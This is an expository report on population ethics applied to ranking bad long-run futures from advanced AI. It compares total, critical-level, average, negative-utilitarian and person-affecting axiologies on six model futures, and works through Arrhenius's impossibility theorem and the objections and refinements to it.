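# Ranking Bad Futures When Theories of Population Ethics Conflict

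## Bad futures and the theories that rank them

Advanced artificial intelligence could damage the long-run future by causing human extinction, helping a small group set up a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, or leaving AI systems in charge instead of people. Researchers also worry about futures with very large populations living poor lives, or with suffering on a vast scale. The people who work to prevent these outcomes have limited money, staff and political attention to divide among them. How to divide these resources depends partly on how likely each outcome is, how far anyone can change the odds, and how bad the outcomes are compared with each other. Someone who funds work against extinction ahead of work against dictatorship has made a judgment about how bad the two are, even if only that the difference is too small to matter.

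These futures are hard to compare because they differ in how many people ever live and in who those people are. A population axiology is a theory of which of two populations is better when their size, membership and welfare may all differ. Philosophers have proposed many conflicting axiologies. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking can meet five plausible conditions together, so there is little hope of finding one that everyone finds acceptable.

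An axiology is only part of a moral theory. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that an axiology leaves open whether people ought to bring about the best outcome they can, one that is good enough, or the best one they can reach without breaking certain rules. But most approaches to morality give some weight to how good outcomes are, so most need an axiology.

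### Existential catastrophe

Writers on these risks often group the outcomes together as existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Toby Ord later shortened it to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) went through the possible meanings one by one, which shows how much the term presupposes.

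The best definition of catastrophe in terms of extinction is the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. The extinction has to be premature because humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. The definition isn't limited to the human species because nothing need have gone wrong if people's distant descendants evolved into a different species or moved to other planets. Greaves allows that even a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing need not be a catastrophe, provided those systems went on to create many beings with good lives. The definition still leaves out cases that frighten analysts just as much: a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild, a totalitarian regime with permanent control of the world, or a climate so altered that the Earth supports far fewer people from then on.

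On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, these cases and extinction both involve a loss of potential. Greaves considers several meanings of that word. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world with technology that will very probably keep it in power until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, no potential has been lost, since that future remains possible. If potential means how well things would go if humanity followed the best available policy, the definition leaves out dictatorships it should include, because they can leave good policies available that nobody expects humanity to follow. Expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability, avoids both problems. A takeover that makes grim futures almost certain greatly lowers expected value, even if a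 small chance of escape remains.

Greaves accordingly prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value. In symbols, let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) the expected value supposing that some event C happens, and E(X) the expected value supposing that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

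E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

The left side is the value lost through the event. The bracket on the right is the value that would be lost through immediate extinction, which Greaves uses as the measure of the total value of humanity's future. The fraction α is the share of that value that counts as "large". Greaves does not fix α, and either 90% or 50% would be acceptable.

Greaves uses "supposing" in a causal sense, technically called counterfactual imaging, in which an event changes the probabilities only of things it would bring about. If a dictatorship used AI to make itself permanent and only its inner core knew, anyone who later found out and updated in the ordinary way would think far worse of the future than before. But the damage happened at the takeover, and causal supposition gives that result because the discovery didn't make the dictatorship permanent.

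Because the definition requires permanence, the category does not quite match how bad events are, even before any question of theory arises. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, more than the expected number of people from the year 2200 onwards, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could match that of extinction. Greaves still sees reason to exclude such an event from the definition, since the realistic dangers all lower welfare across the whole future.

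The larger difficulty is that every quantity in the inequality is an average of values, which have to come from an axiology because the definition doesn't supply them. Greaves notes that the enormous badness of extinction follows quite naturally if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare in it. It is much less clear on theories that tie value to how particular people fare, and theories that give strong priority to suffering are less likely to imply it at all. Some writers hold that even if the sum of welfare determines how good a world is, early extinction would be an improvement because of what humans do to other animals. For simplicity, Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and uses it as the benchmark, adding that anyone who rejects this assumption would need a different benchmark.

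Even given an axiology, the inequality only sets a threshold. An event that destroys 95% of the value of the future meets it, and so does an event that replaces a good future with one far worse than nothing. Both events get the same label, which does not rank them. The lack of a ranking matters a good deal if one accepts the principle, attributed to Bostrom and disputed in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of impartial altruists.

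### Welfare levels

The axiologies below all rank futures by how many people ever live and how good each life is for the person who lives it. A person's welfare level is how good their life as a whole is for them. Welfare levels are numbers on a scale where ratios of differences are meaningful, so a gain from 10 to 30 is twice a gain from 10 to 20. Nobody can measure lives this exactly. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023), a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, treats such units as a simplification for illustration, and so does this report.

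On the scale used here, a life at level 0 is neutral, meaning it is neither worth living nor not worth living. It might contain nothing of value or disvalue, or exactly equal amounts of both. A life at level 1 is barely worth living, one at 80 is excellent and one at −100 is terrible. A life at level 1 is slightly good, not bad, and the person living it has some reason to be glad of it.

Population axiologists also set aside values other than welfare, such as whether people get what they deserve or whether a culture survives. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that this doesn't mean denying that such things matter. It assumes that they can stay fixed while welfare varies. This is a strong assumption for real catastrophes, since a dictatorship would be unlikely to leave justice and culture unchanged.

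### Five axiologies

The total view is the simplest. Write N for the number of people who ever live and Q for their average welfare. Then

Value = N × Q

and the better population is the one with the larger sum. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred at level 5 come out exactly equal, at 1,000 units each. The attraction is easy to state: a life worth living is a good thing, and more of a good thing is better. It makes no difference whether extra welfare goes to someone who already exists or to someone new. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill draw a consequence that may surprise people who like the general idea, namely that creating a new person at level 100 does more good than raising an existing person from level 1 to level 100. The first adds 100 units and the second adds 99.

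Most alternatives to the total view began as attempts to escape what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. One escape is to raise the bar that a new life has to clear. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before adding up, as Thornley describes. With c for the critical level,

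Value = N × (Q − c)

Here c is 5. A life at level 8 adds 3 to the value of the world, and a life at level 3 takes 2 away, although it is good for the person who lives it. So no number of lives at level 1 can be better than a population of excellent lives. The view also keeps an attractive feature of the total view, which is the case where c is 0: the value a new life adds doesn't depend on how many other people there are or how well they live.

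The average view gives that feature up. Its formula is

Value = Q

with the average taken over everyone who ever lives, past people included. It appeals to anyone who thinks that quality of life matters and sheer numbers do not, and it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion directly, because extra people can never make up for a fall in the average. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill report that it has very little support among moral philosophers. It earns its place here partly because it makes the value of new lives depend on lives already over. Suppose n people have lived at an average of q, and m more people then live at level w. The average changes by

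m × (w − q) / (n + m)

New lives therefore raise the average only if they are better than the average so far, and a good life below that average counts as a loss. When m is small compared with n, each new life changes the average by almost exactly (w − q)/n, so the view works like a critical-level view with the past average as the critical level. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove a much more general result. Given a large enough background population that nobody's choices affect, a wide range of theories that do not simply add up lives converge in their implications with some theory that does.

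Variable value theories are a compromise between the total view and the average view. They give each additional life less weight as the population grows, so they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Every population in the model below is large, so these theories resemble the average view there.

Negative utilitarianism, in its strong form, counts only suffering. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) gives it a single aim, to make the sum of negative well-being as small as possible. Weaker versions also give happiness some weight. The idea goes back to Karl Popper. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (Ord 2013) quotes his remark that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while nothing similar calls on anyone to increase the happiness of a man who is doing well already. That thought is most of what makes the theory attractive,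 even to people who reject it. Popper, as Ord notes, rejected the theory too. His remark was part of a set of rules of thumb for public policy, and it was a critic, R. N. Smart, who introduced the name "negative utilitarianism".

In the model, the value of a population on this view is the sum of the welfare of everyone whose life is below 0:

Value = sum of w over all lives with w below 0

This is cruder than the theory it represents. Excellent lives contain toothache and grief, which a negative utilitarian who counts all suffering would include. On that stricter reading, adding any number of excellent lives would make the world somewhat worse. The model ignores suffering inside lives that are good overall because the amount can't be worked out from a single lifetime number.

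The last of the five makes room for a common conviction about having children. Many people think that a couple has no moral reason to have a child merely because the child would be happy, but a strong reason not to have one whose life would be nothing but pain. Jan Narveson's slogan for the first half was that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The asymmetric person-affecting view turns both halves into a ranking. Creating a bad life makes things worse, creating a good life does not make them better, and the welfare of people who already exist counts in full:

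Value = sum of w over existing people + sum of w over new lives with w below 0

This is the simplest theory in its family, and its simplicity leaves it open to an objection. Greaves sets out the argument, which is due to the philosopher John Broome. Suppose that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Then adding her at level 5 and adding her at level 100 both leave the world as good as it was, so the two additions are equally good. But adding her at level 100 is plainly better. The formula above does rank the two additions equally, since every new life above 0 contributes nothing. On subtler versions of the theory, the world with the extra person is neither better nor worse than the world without her, nor equally good, which leaves room to prefer level 100 to level 5. These versions do not assign one number to each population, so they cannot appear in a table of numbers.

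The asymmetric view and negative utilitarianism differ sharply about people already alive. If everyone died in their sleep tonight, the welfare they would otherwise have had would count as a loss under the asymmetric view but not under negative utilitarianism.

### Six model futures

The six futures here are fixed examples for comparing how the formulas behave, not forecasts. They all share a Common past of 10¹¹ lives (a hundred billion, roughly the number of people ever born) at an average welfare of 10. The Common past includes everyone alive now, whose welfare is the same in all six futures. The futures differ only in the lives that come afterwards.

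Empty has no further lives. The present generation lives out its time and has no successors, so this future represents extinction without the killing. Good is a benchmark, with 10¹² further lives at level 80. Crowded has a thousand times as many further lives, 10¹⁵, each at level 1. Mixed adds 10¹² terrible lives to Crowded, so about one new life in a thousand is at −100. In Torment only 10⁹ people follow, one for every hundred in the Common past, all at −100. Bleak has ten thousand times as many new people as Torment, 10¹³, each at −1, just below neutral.

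Real outcomes are harder to classify. A permanent dictatorship might resemble Crowded or Bleak, or something better than either, depending on how its subjects lived.

| Future | Lives added | Total view | Critical level 5 | Average view | Negative utilitarianism and asymmetric person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Good | 10¹² at 80 | 8 × 10¹³ | 7.5 × 10¹³ | 73.6 | 0 |
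| Crowded | 10¹⁵ at 1 | 10¹⁵ | −4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 10¹⁵ at 1, 10¹² at −100 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | −4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 | −10¹⁴ |
| Torment | 10⁹ at −100 | −10¹¹ | −1.05 × 10¹¹ | 8.9 | −10¹¹ |
| Bleak | 10¹³ at −1 | −10¹³ | −6 × 10¹³ | −0.9 | −10¹³ |

The entries leave out the Common past, except under the average view. On each of the other theories, the past adds the same amount to every future (10¹² on the total view, for example), so leaving it out changes no ranking and gives Empty a value of 0. The average view's entries include the past because it is part of what that view averages over.

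On the total view, the lives at level 1 in Mixed contribute 10¹⁵ × 1 = 10¹⁵ and the terrible lives contribute 10¹² × (−100) = −10¹⁴, for a total of 9 × 10¹⁴. On the critical-level view, each life at −1 in Bleak is 6 below the critical level, so the total is 10¹³ × (−6) = −6 × 10¹³.

On the average view the value of Good is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives divided by their number:

(10¹¹ × 10 + 10¹² × 80) / (10¹¹ + 10¹²) = (8.1 × 10¹³) / (1.1 × 10¹²) = 73.6

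In Torment, by contrast, past lives outnumber new ones a hundred to one. Each new life is 110 below the past average of 10, so together they lower the average by about a hundredth of that, or 1.1, to about 8.9.

In Mixed, negative utilitarianism leaves out the 10¹⁵ lives at level 1, since none of them is below 0, so the total is 10¹² × (−100) = −10¹⁴. The asymmetric view also counts the welfare of existing people, but this is the same in every future and can be left out of the comparison. For Bleak, that leaves the 10¹³ new lives at −1, or −10¹³. The two theories share a column only because existing people fare the same in every future. Their values would differ for a future in which AI killed the present generation.

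The numbers can be compared only within a column. A value of 73.6 on the average view and one of 8 × 10¹³ on the total view have no common unit, and, as Greaves and Ord observe, multiplying all of a theory's values by a million would not change its ranking.

### Greaves's definition applied to the model

With these values, we can apply the inequality for existential catastrophe. Suppose that everyone confidently expects Good, that some event would replace it with one of the other futures, and that α is 50%. Empty represents immediate extinction.

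On the total view, the future is then worth 8 × 10¹³, the gap between Good and Empty. Switching to Empty loses all of that value, and switching to Torment or Bleak loses slightly more, 8.01 × 10¹³ and 9 × 10¹³ respectively, so all three switches are existential catastrophes. Switches to Crowded and Mixed are not, because both raise the total more than tenfold. They would qualify as "existential eucatastrophes", a term Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt coined for events roughly as good as existential catastrophes are bad.

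If the critical level is 5, the switch to Crowded becomes a catastrophe, with a loss more than fifty times that of extinction. On the average view, all five switches are catastrophes.

Negative utilitarianism and the asymmetric view give the strangest results. Good and Empty both have value 0, so extinction loses no value and is not a catastrophe. The threshold for everything else is also 0, so an event that produced a single life slightly below neutral would pass it. Mixed and Torment both qualify, although Mixed is a thousand times as bad. If the expected future already contains suffering, the threshold becomes negative. If people expected Torment, for example, an event that spared a quarter of the victims would satisfy the inequality and count as an existential catastrophe, because the formula is based on the assumption that extinction would be a loss. Greaves leaves open which benchmark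 should replace extinction in such a case, and suspects that the answer depends on why extinction is not so bad.

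## Arrhenius's proof that no ranking meets five plausible conditions

The axiologies compared above disagree about most of the model futures. Since the 1980s philosophers have been proving that an axiology that kept the attractions of each would conflict with convictions that many people hold. The best-known argument of this kind is the Mere Addition Paradox, which Parfit published in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

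### The Mere Addition Paradox

One version of the paradox involves three populations. In A, 100 people live at level 90. In A+, the same 100 people live at level 91, and 10,000 other people live at level 1. In Z, 10,100 people live at level 2.

A+ seems better than A because everyone in A gains and the added people have lives that are slightly good for them. This judgment reflects Dominance Addition, the principle that if everyone in a population becomes better off and extra people with lives worth living are added, the result is better.

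Z in turn seems at least as good as A+. Moving from A+ to Z takes 89 units from each of the original 100 people, or 8,900 in all, and gives one unit to each of the other 10,000. The total rises from 19,100 to 20,200, the average rises from about 1.9 to 2, and the inequality disappears. This step relies on Inequality Aversion, which applies to any number of people at a high level and any two lower levels. For some number of people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups lived at the middle level instead.

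By transitivity, if Z is at least as good as A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. But A contains only excellent lives, and Z contains only lives barely worth living. The same two steps can start from any population of excellent lives, however large, so they lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

A defender of the total view accepts both steps and the conclusion. On the average view, A+ is far worse than A because the average falls from 90 to about 1.9. On a critical-level view with the level set at 5, A+ is also worse, because the value falls from 8,500 to −31,400. These two views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by rejecting Dominance Addition. They therefore imply that a change can make things worse even though it benefits everyone who already existed and adds only lives worth living.

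The paradox is a problem only for people who find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable, and some philosophers accept that conclusion, for reasons given in the next section. Arrhenius wanted a theorem that would be a problem for them too.

### The five conditions

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proved that no population axiology satisfies five conditions at once, none of which directly forbids the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius later numbered this theorem the sixth of six such theorems and regards it as the strongest. Each condition applies "other things being equal", meaning that the populations being compared differ only in who exists and how well they live.

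Egalitarian Dominance is the least controversial condition. Under it, a population in which everyone has the same welfare is better than any population of the same size in which everyone has lower welfare. For example, a million people at welfare level 50 are better than a million people at levels between 10 and 40.

General Non-Extreme Priority limits how much weight the worst-off can have. Suppose we can either raise one person from −100 to −99 or raise everyone in a large group from 1 to 80. The condition requires that, for some size of group, helping the group is at least as good as helping the one person. The size can be any number, however large, but a sufficient size must exist for every starting level of the one person, and it must not depend on who else exists.

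Non-Elitism does the same for the best-off. If one person lives at 80 and a large enough group lives at 1, it would be at least as good for everyone to live at 79. The best-off person loses one unit and each of the others gains 78. As with General Non-Extreme Priority, the single person's loss is slight, which will be important later.

Weak Non-Sadism is the condition that, for some number of lives at some negative level (say, 1,000 lives at −100), adding those lives to a population is never better than adding lives worth living, however many good lives are added. Again, anyone who thinks 1,000 is too few can pick a larger number or a worse life.

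Weak Quality Addition replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion. Under this condition, there is some number of terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. For example, the future Good adds 10¹² lives at 80, while the future Mixed adds 10¹² lives at −100 and 10¹⁵ lives at 1. If those numbers satisfy the condition, Good is at least as good as Mixed, and would remain so if Mixed contained 10³⁰ lives at 1. Arrhenius observes that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still accept this condition, because they might give more moral weight to suffering than to happiness.

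### The proof

Each condition except Egalitarian Dominance states that some number is large enough, and the proof works whatever that number is. The figures here are only illustrative. Arrhenius's proof uses four lemmas, and the first two turn slight losses for one person into large losses for many.

The argument starts with a million people at welfare level 80 and a crowd at level 1. By Non-Elitism, one person can fall from 80 to 79 without making things worse, as long as enough of the crowd rise from 1 to 79. Repeating this for each of the million puts everyone involved at 79 and makes the group larger. In the next round, the whole enlarged group falls to 78 while more of the crowd rise from 1 to 78. After 78 rounds, everyone is at level 2. By transitivity, this equal population is at least as good as the original one. The group at least doubles in every round of Arrhenius's construction,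 so the final population can contain more than 10²³ people for each one who started at 80. A ranking might meet the lemma with far fewer, and the example below uses about a hundred for each.

The second lemma applies General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way. Raising one person from −100 to −99 is no improvement if enough other people have to fall from 80 to 3. The same is true of each of the 103 one-point steps from −100 to 3. Adding together the people who would fall at each step gives a group large enough that keeping them all at 80 and one person at −100 is at least as good as having everyone at 3. Repeating this for 1,000 people at −100 gives a larger group, say 100,000. So a population with 100,000 people at 80 and 1,000 at −100 is at least as good as one with all 101,000 at 3.

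The third lemma combines this result with Weak Quality Addition, which implies that adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding 1,000 lives at −100 and any number at 3. Suppose that 100,000 other people at 80 are present in both cases. The second lemma implies that the population with the terrible lives is at least as good as one in which the 1,000 people at −100 and the 100,000 people at 80 are all at 3 instead. It follows that, whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any sufficiently large number of lives barely worth living. This principle no longer mentions terrible lives and is very close to the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion.

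The published proof of this lemma has a small error. It needs a slightly stronger version of Weak Quality Addition than Arrhenius stated, a point Thornley credits to a manuscript by the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021). Arrhenius's wording lets the number of terrible lives depend on who else exists, but the lemma then adds people to the background, and how many it adds depends on the number of terrible lives. The wording above repairs the proof by fixing the number of terrible lives in advance. Thornley still finds the condition compelling in this form.

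The fourth lemma produces the contradiction by arranging five populations in a circle.

1. 101 million people at 2 are at least as good as 1 million at 80 with 100 million at 1, by repeated use of Non-Elitism.
2. 1 million at 80 with 100 million at 1 are at least as good as 1 million at 80 with 1,000 at −100, by Weak Non-Sadism.
3. 1 million at 80 with 1,000 at −100 are at least as good as 900,000 at 80 with 101,000 at 3, by repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority.
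4. 900,000 at 80 with 101,000 at 3 are at least as good as 101 million at 3, by the third lemma.
5. 101 million at 3 are better than 101 million at 2, by Egalitarian Dominance.

By transitivity, having 101 million people at level 2 is better than having 101 million people at level 2, which is impossible. So at least one of the five conditions is false, or betterness is not transitive.

The circle also makes it easy to see which of the conditions each familiar theory violates. The values in the following table are in millions, except those for the average view, and assume that nobody exists outside the populations listed.

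| Population | Total view | Critical level 5 | Average view | Negative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 million at 2 | 202 | −303 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 million at 80, 100 million at 1 | 180 | −325 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 million at 80, 1,000 at −100 | 79.9 | 74.9 | 79.8 | −0.1 |
| 900,000 at 80, 101,000 at 3 | 72.3 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 0 |
| 101 million at 3 | 303 | −202 | 3.0 | 0 |

If a theory met all the conditions, its values would never rise on the way down a column, yet the bottom value would be higher than the top one, which is impossible. On the total view, the value rises from 72.3 to 303 in the last row, so this view conflicts with Weak Quality Addition. With a critical level of 5, and on the average view, the value rises when 1,000 terrible lives replace 100 million lives at welfare level 1, so both theories conflict with Weak Non-Sadism. Negative utilitarianism conflicts with General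 Non-Extreme Priority, since no number of excellent lives makes up for a slight increase in one person's suffering. It also conflicts with Egalitarian Dominance, because it treats 101 million people at level 3 as equally good as 101 million at level 2. If everyone in the table is a new person, the asymmetric view gives the same values as negative utilitarianism and conflicts with the same conditions.

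All of these theories would still fail if the numbers were bigger. On the total view, for instance, raising the number of excellent lives from 900,000 to 900 billion only increases the number of lives at level 3 needed to outweigh them.

### Incomparable populations

Many people react to such examples by doubting that every pair of populations can be compared. Perhaps neither of two very different populations is better than the other, yet they are not equally good. A ranking that allows this is transitive but incomplete.

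Arrhenius's theorem already allows for incomparability, since it assumes that the ranking is transitive but not that it is complete. In each of the first four comparisons in the circle, one population is at least as good as another, and in the fifth, one is better. Anyone who holds that two neighbouring populations in the circle are incomparable denies one of these comparisons, and so must reject at least one of the conditions that support it. On critical-range views, for example, adding a life within some range of welfare levels makes the world neither better, worse nor equally good. These views conflict with Weak Non-Sadism in this way if the range includes lives a little above level 1.

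Incomparability makes slightly more difference in the Mere Addition Paradox. Thornley's version of Dominance Addition says only that the change from A to A+ does not make things worse. A and A+ could then be incomparable, so a person could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion that Z is better than A. But they still could not consistently say that A, the small, happy population, is better than Z. Since Z is at least as good as A+, A would then also be better than A+, which Dominance Addition rules out.

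### Giving up transitivity

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that results like these show that "better than" is not transitive. If so, all five conditions can be true together, and the five populations form a circle, each at least as good as the next.

John Broome thinks "better than" cannot be intransitive because transitivity is part of its meaning. Arrhenius is inclined to agree but does not rest his case on this. The practical problem is that someone choosing among all five populations could start with any of them and return to it through a series of changes, each for the better or for no worse. Temkin himself worried that there might be no rational basis for choosing between virtually any alternatives.

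Arrhenius also reports having restated the theorems as claims about what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The result is a situation in which every available option is wrong. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, objects that the restated theorems rely on a doubtful version of Inequality Aversion about choice. Suppose one could either lift a large number of people from barely good lives to the best lives imaginable, or give everyone in a still larger population one extra second of mild pleasure. Carlson thinks it reasonable to hold that one ought to lift the first group, no matter how many people would get the extra second. Whether this is reasonable depends on how welfare works, and the original theorem is also weakest in what it assumes about welfare.

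### Whether small steps connect all lives

The first two lemmas depend on moving people between excellent, barely good and terrible lives in slight steps. This requires a finite chain of slight differences between any two welfare levels, an assumption now called Finite Fine-Grainedness. The assumption is true by construction on the whole-number scale used here, where 80 is 79 small steps from 1, but Carlson and Thomas independently pointed out that it may not be true of lives.

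Roger Crisp's story of Haydn and the oyster shows why. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77 after a successful and cheerful career, and the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Each extra day seems to make the oyster's life better by the same small amount. Yet many people think that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. If both judgments are right, Finite Fine-Grainedness can hold only if some series of slight improvements other than adding days would make the oyster's life as good as Haydn's.

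Carlson makes the idea precise by representing a welfare level as a pair of integers, (h, l). The first is the amount of a higher good, such as autonomy or love, and the second is the amount of a lower good, such as mild pleasure. The life with more of the higher good is better, and the lower good only breaks ties. Infinitely many levels lie between (1, 1) and (2, 1), beginning with (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and ending with (2, −2), (2, −1), (2, 0). Every level has a next one just above it, but no finite number of these steps leads from (1, 1) to (2, 1).

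Arrhenius considered whether there might be infinitely many welfare levels between two others, and replied that one could always pick out a finite series with gaps as small as one liked. Carlson gives a counterexample in which welfare levels correspond to all the numbers below 0 and all the numbers above 10. There is a level between any two levels, but every finite series that runs from the negative levels to the positive ones must contain a gap of more than 10.

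One way to rank populations is to add up their higher goods and lower goods separately, then compare the totals for the higher goods first. Carlson calls this non-Archimedean totalism, and Thornley calls it Lexical Totalism. It satisfies all five conditions as stated in words. Let an excellent life be (1, 0), a terrible life (−1, 0), and a life at level 1, 2 or 3 in the old scale (0, 1), (0, 2) or (0, 3). Weak Quality Addition holds because adding excellent lives raises the total of higher goods, while adding terrible lives lowers it, however many barely good lives come with them. Weak Non-Sadism holds because adding positive lives always raises total welfare and adding negative lives always lowers it.

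On this view, the first comparison in the circle fails. A million excellent lives with 100 million at level 1 have a total of (1,000,000, 100,000,000), which is better than the (0, 202,000,000) of 101 million people at level 2. But the view does not conflict with Non-Elitism, because that condition is about slight losses, and no slight loss takes a person from an excellent life to one without any higher goods. The 78 rounds of levelling down would therefore stop before anyone lost all their higher goods.

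Thomas (2018), in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology*, finds that some of Arrhenius's other theorems depend on the same assumption about welfare. The rest, he finds, use Inequality Aversion, the principle behind the move from A+ to Z, which is supposedly egalitarian but does not properly reflect egalitarian intuitions. Carlson agrees that the name is misleading, because the total view satisfies the condition even though it gives no importance to how welfare is distributed. If A+ contained Haydns and oysters, someone who disliked inequality could still refuse to give up all the Haydns so that each oyster could live a day longer.

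It is hard to settle whether such gaps exist. The argument for Finite Fine-Grainedness that Thornley considers assumes that autonomy, love and every other plausible higher good come in small amounts, and that a small difference in one of these goods makes only a small difference to welfare. Carlson suggests that the gap could arise from a combination of ordinary goods. An excellent life may need friendship, knowledge, freedom and purposeful activity, and adding a kind of good that a life has wholly lacked may never be a slight improvement. This is plausible for a lifelong friendship but less so for one friendly conversation in an otherwise friendless life, and a gap requires that at some point even the smallest addition makes a large difference. Still, the theorem was supposed to rest on premises that hardly anyone would question, and Finite Fine-Grainedness depends on a disputed theory of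 welfare.

### Vagueness

Thomas (2016), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Topics in Population Ethics*, considers vagueness as another way to soften the theorems. Many of them resemble the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. Few people conclude that there are no heaps, or that a single grain is one. Similarly, each slight fall in welfare may seem acceptable if enough other people benefit, although the whole series is not. Some step makes things worse, but it may be indeterminate which one. Thomas argues that some of the impossibility theorems have little more force than arguments about heaps.

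Thomas is less optimistic about finding a good theory of this kind, and an argument against one of Parfit's late proposals shows why. Under that proposal, each extra life worth living adds value that does not diminish as numbers grow, but enough excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones. Let Z now be a large population of lives barely worth living, and let Z+ have ten times as many such lives. Getting Z+ for certain seems better than a gamble that almost certainly gives Z, with a tiny chance of a population of excellent lives instead.

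Suppose this is so when the chance is one in a hundred. Then the excellent population cannot be much more than a hundred times as far above Z in value as Z+ is, though Thomas generously allows a factor of a million. But if the value of extra lives does not diminish, a population with a trillion times as many lives as Z+ would be more than a million times as far above Z as Z+ is. It would therefore be better than the excellent population, which is the conclusion Parfit was trying to avoid. The argument does not require exact values, so appealing to vagueness alone does not answer it.

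### How risk restores the theorem

Thornley uses risk to prove a version of the theorem that doesn't assume welfare is fine-grained. Even if there is a large gap in welfare between a life with autonomy and one without it, the probability of losing autonomy can rise by an arbitrarily small amount.

Thornley therefore replaces two conditions with risky versions. The risky version of Non-Elitism concerns one person with an autonomous life and many others whose lives contain only mild pleasure. It says that if the one person's risk of ending up with a life of mere pleasure rises by some tiny fixed amount, giving enough of the others slightly more pleasure can compensate. The increase in risk might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin with that chance of heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the probability of even one head would be less than 10⁻⁷³. The risky version of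 General Non-Extreme Priority is similar, except that the person at risk could fall into a debilitating condition and the others would rise from barely good lives to excellent ones.

Applying either risky condition once changes almost nothing, but applying it 10¹⁰⁰ times, with new beneficiaries each time, turns the tiny risk into a certainty. By transitivity, the final outcome is at least as good as the starting point. The risky conditions therefore imply the original ones even where welfare levels are far apart, so Arrhenius's proof still works. Thornley concludes that no ranking of risky prospects can satisfy the two risky conditions, Egalitarian Dominance, Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition all at once.

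A supporter of Lexical Totalism can consistently reject the risky conditions. If the ranking of risky options also compares expected higher goods first, then a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of one person's losing autonomy outweighs any number of mild pleasures. But nearly everything people do changes somebody's risks by more than that, so mild pleasures and pains would hardly ever affect which option was better. The supporter could instead hold that small increases in risk matter only when they push the total past some threshold. Then one increase of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would matter enormously and all the others hardly at all, which is hard to justify. Lexical Totalism is therefore much harder to defend once risk is considered, and every real choice that affects who exists involves risk.

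Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023), in *Population ethics under risk*, take a more general approach. They note that the original conditions rank only populations that are certain to come about, so a theory could absurdly treat all gambles as equally good without violating any of them. To connect gambles with outcomes, they add a principle called State-Wise Dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well however the uncertainty is resolved, and better in at least one possible case. For example, an option that might give Ann an excellent life is better than one that is certain to give her a terrible life.

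With this principle, every impossibility theorem about outcomes that are certain carries over to gambles. Suppose a coin toss will decide the future. If it lands tails, Empty follows whatever anyone does. If it lands heads, the result is one of the five populations in the circle, depending on which option people chose. The options differ only if the coin lands heads, so ranking them produces the same circle. For readers who doubt State-Wise Dominance, Arrhenius and Stefánsson also prove a result from conditions that concern only trade-offs between probability, population size and quality of life. But their framework represents welfare by ordinary numbers, so it assumes Finite Fine-Grainedness. Only Thornley's theorem challenges someone who denies that assumption.

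Risk also creates problems of its own for theories that look attractive without it. Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that if there is no upper limit to how good a population can be, maximising expected value means preferring some gambles that almost certainly end terribly. Let V(x) be the value of a wonderful population and V(y) that of a terrible one. For any probability p below 1, however high, there is a population z good enough that

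p × V(y) + (1 − p) × V(z) > V(x)

Suppose, for example, that the wonderful population is Good and the terrible one is Torment. On the total view, a gamble with a 99.9% chance of Torment and a 0.1% chance of a third future is better than Good for certain if the third future is worth more than about 8.01 × 10¹⁶. A little over 10¹⁵ lives at level 80 would be enough.

The same is true of the average view, if there is no limit to how good a life can be, and of the critical-level view. These theories rule out the Repugnant Conclusion when outcomes are certain, but they favour some gambles that are almost sure to produce a vast population of lives barely worth living over a smaller population of excellent lives. An upper limit on value would prevent this. Arrhenius and Stefánsson are sceptical of theories with such a limit, but they grant that their own results may be some reason to reconsider.

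### Whether any future is really better

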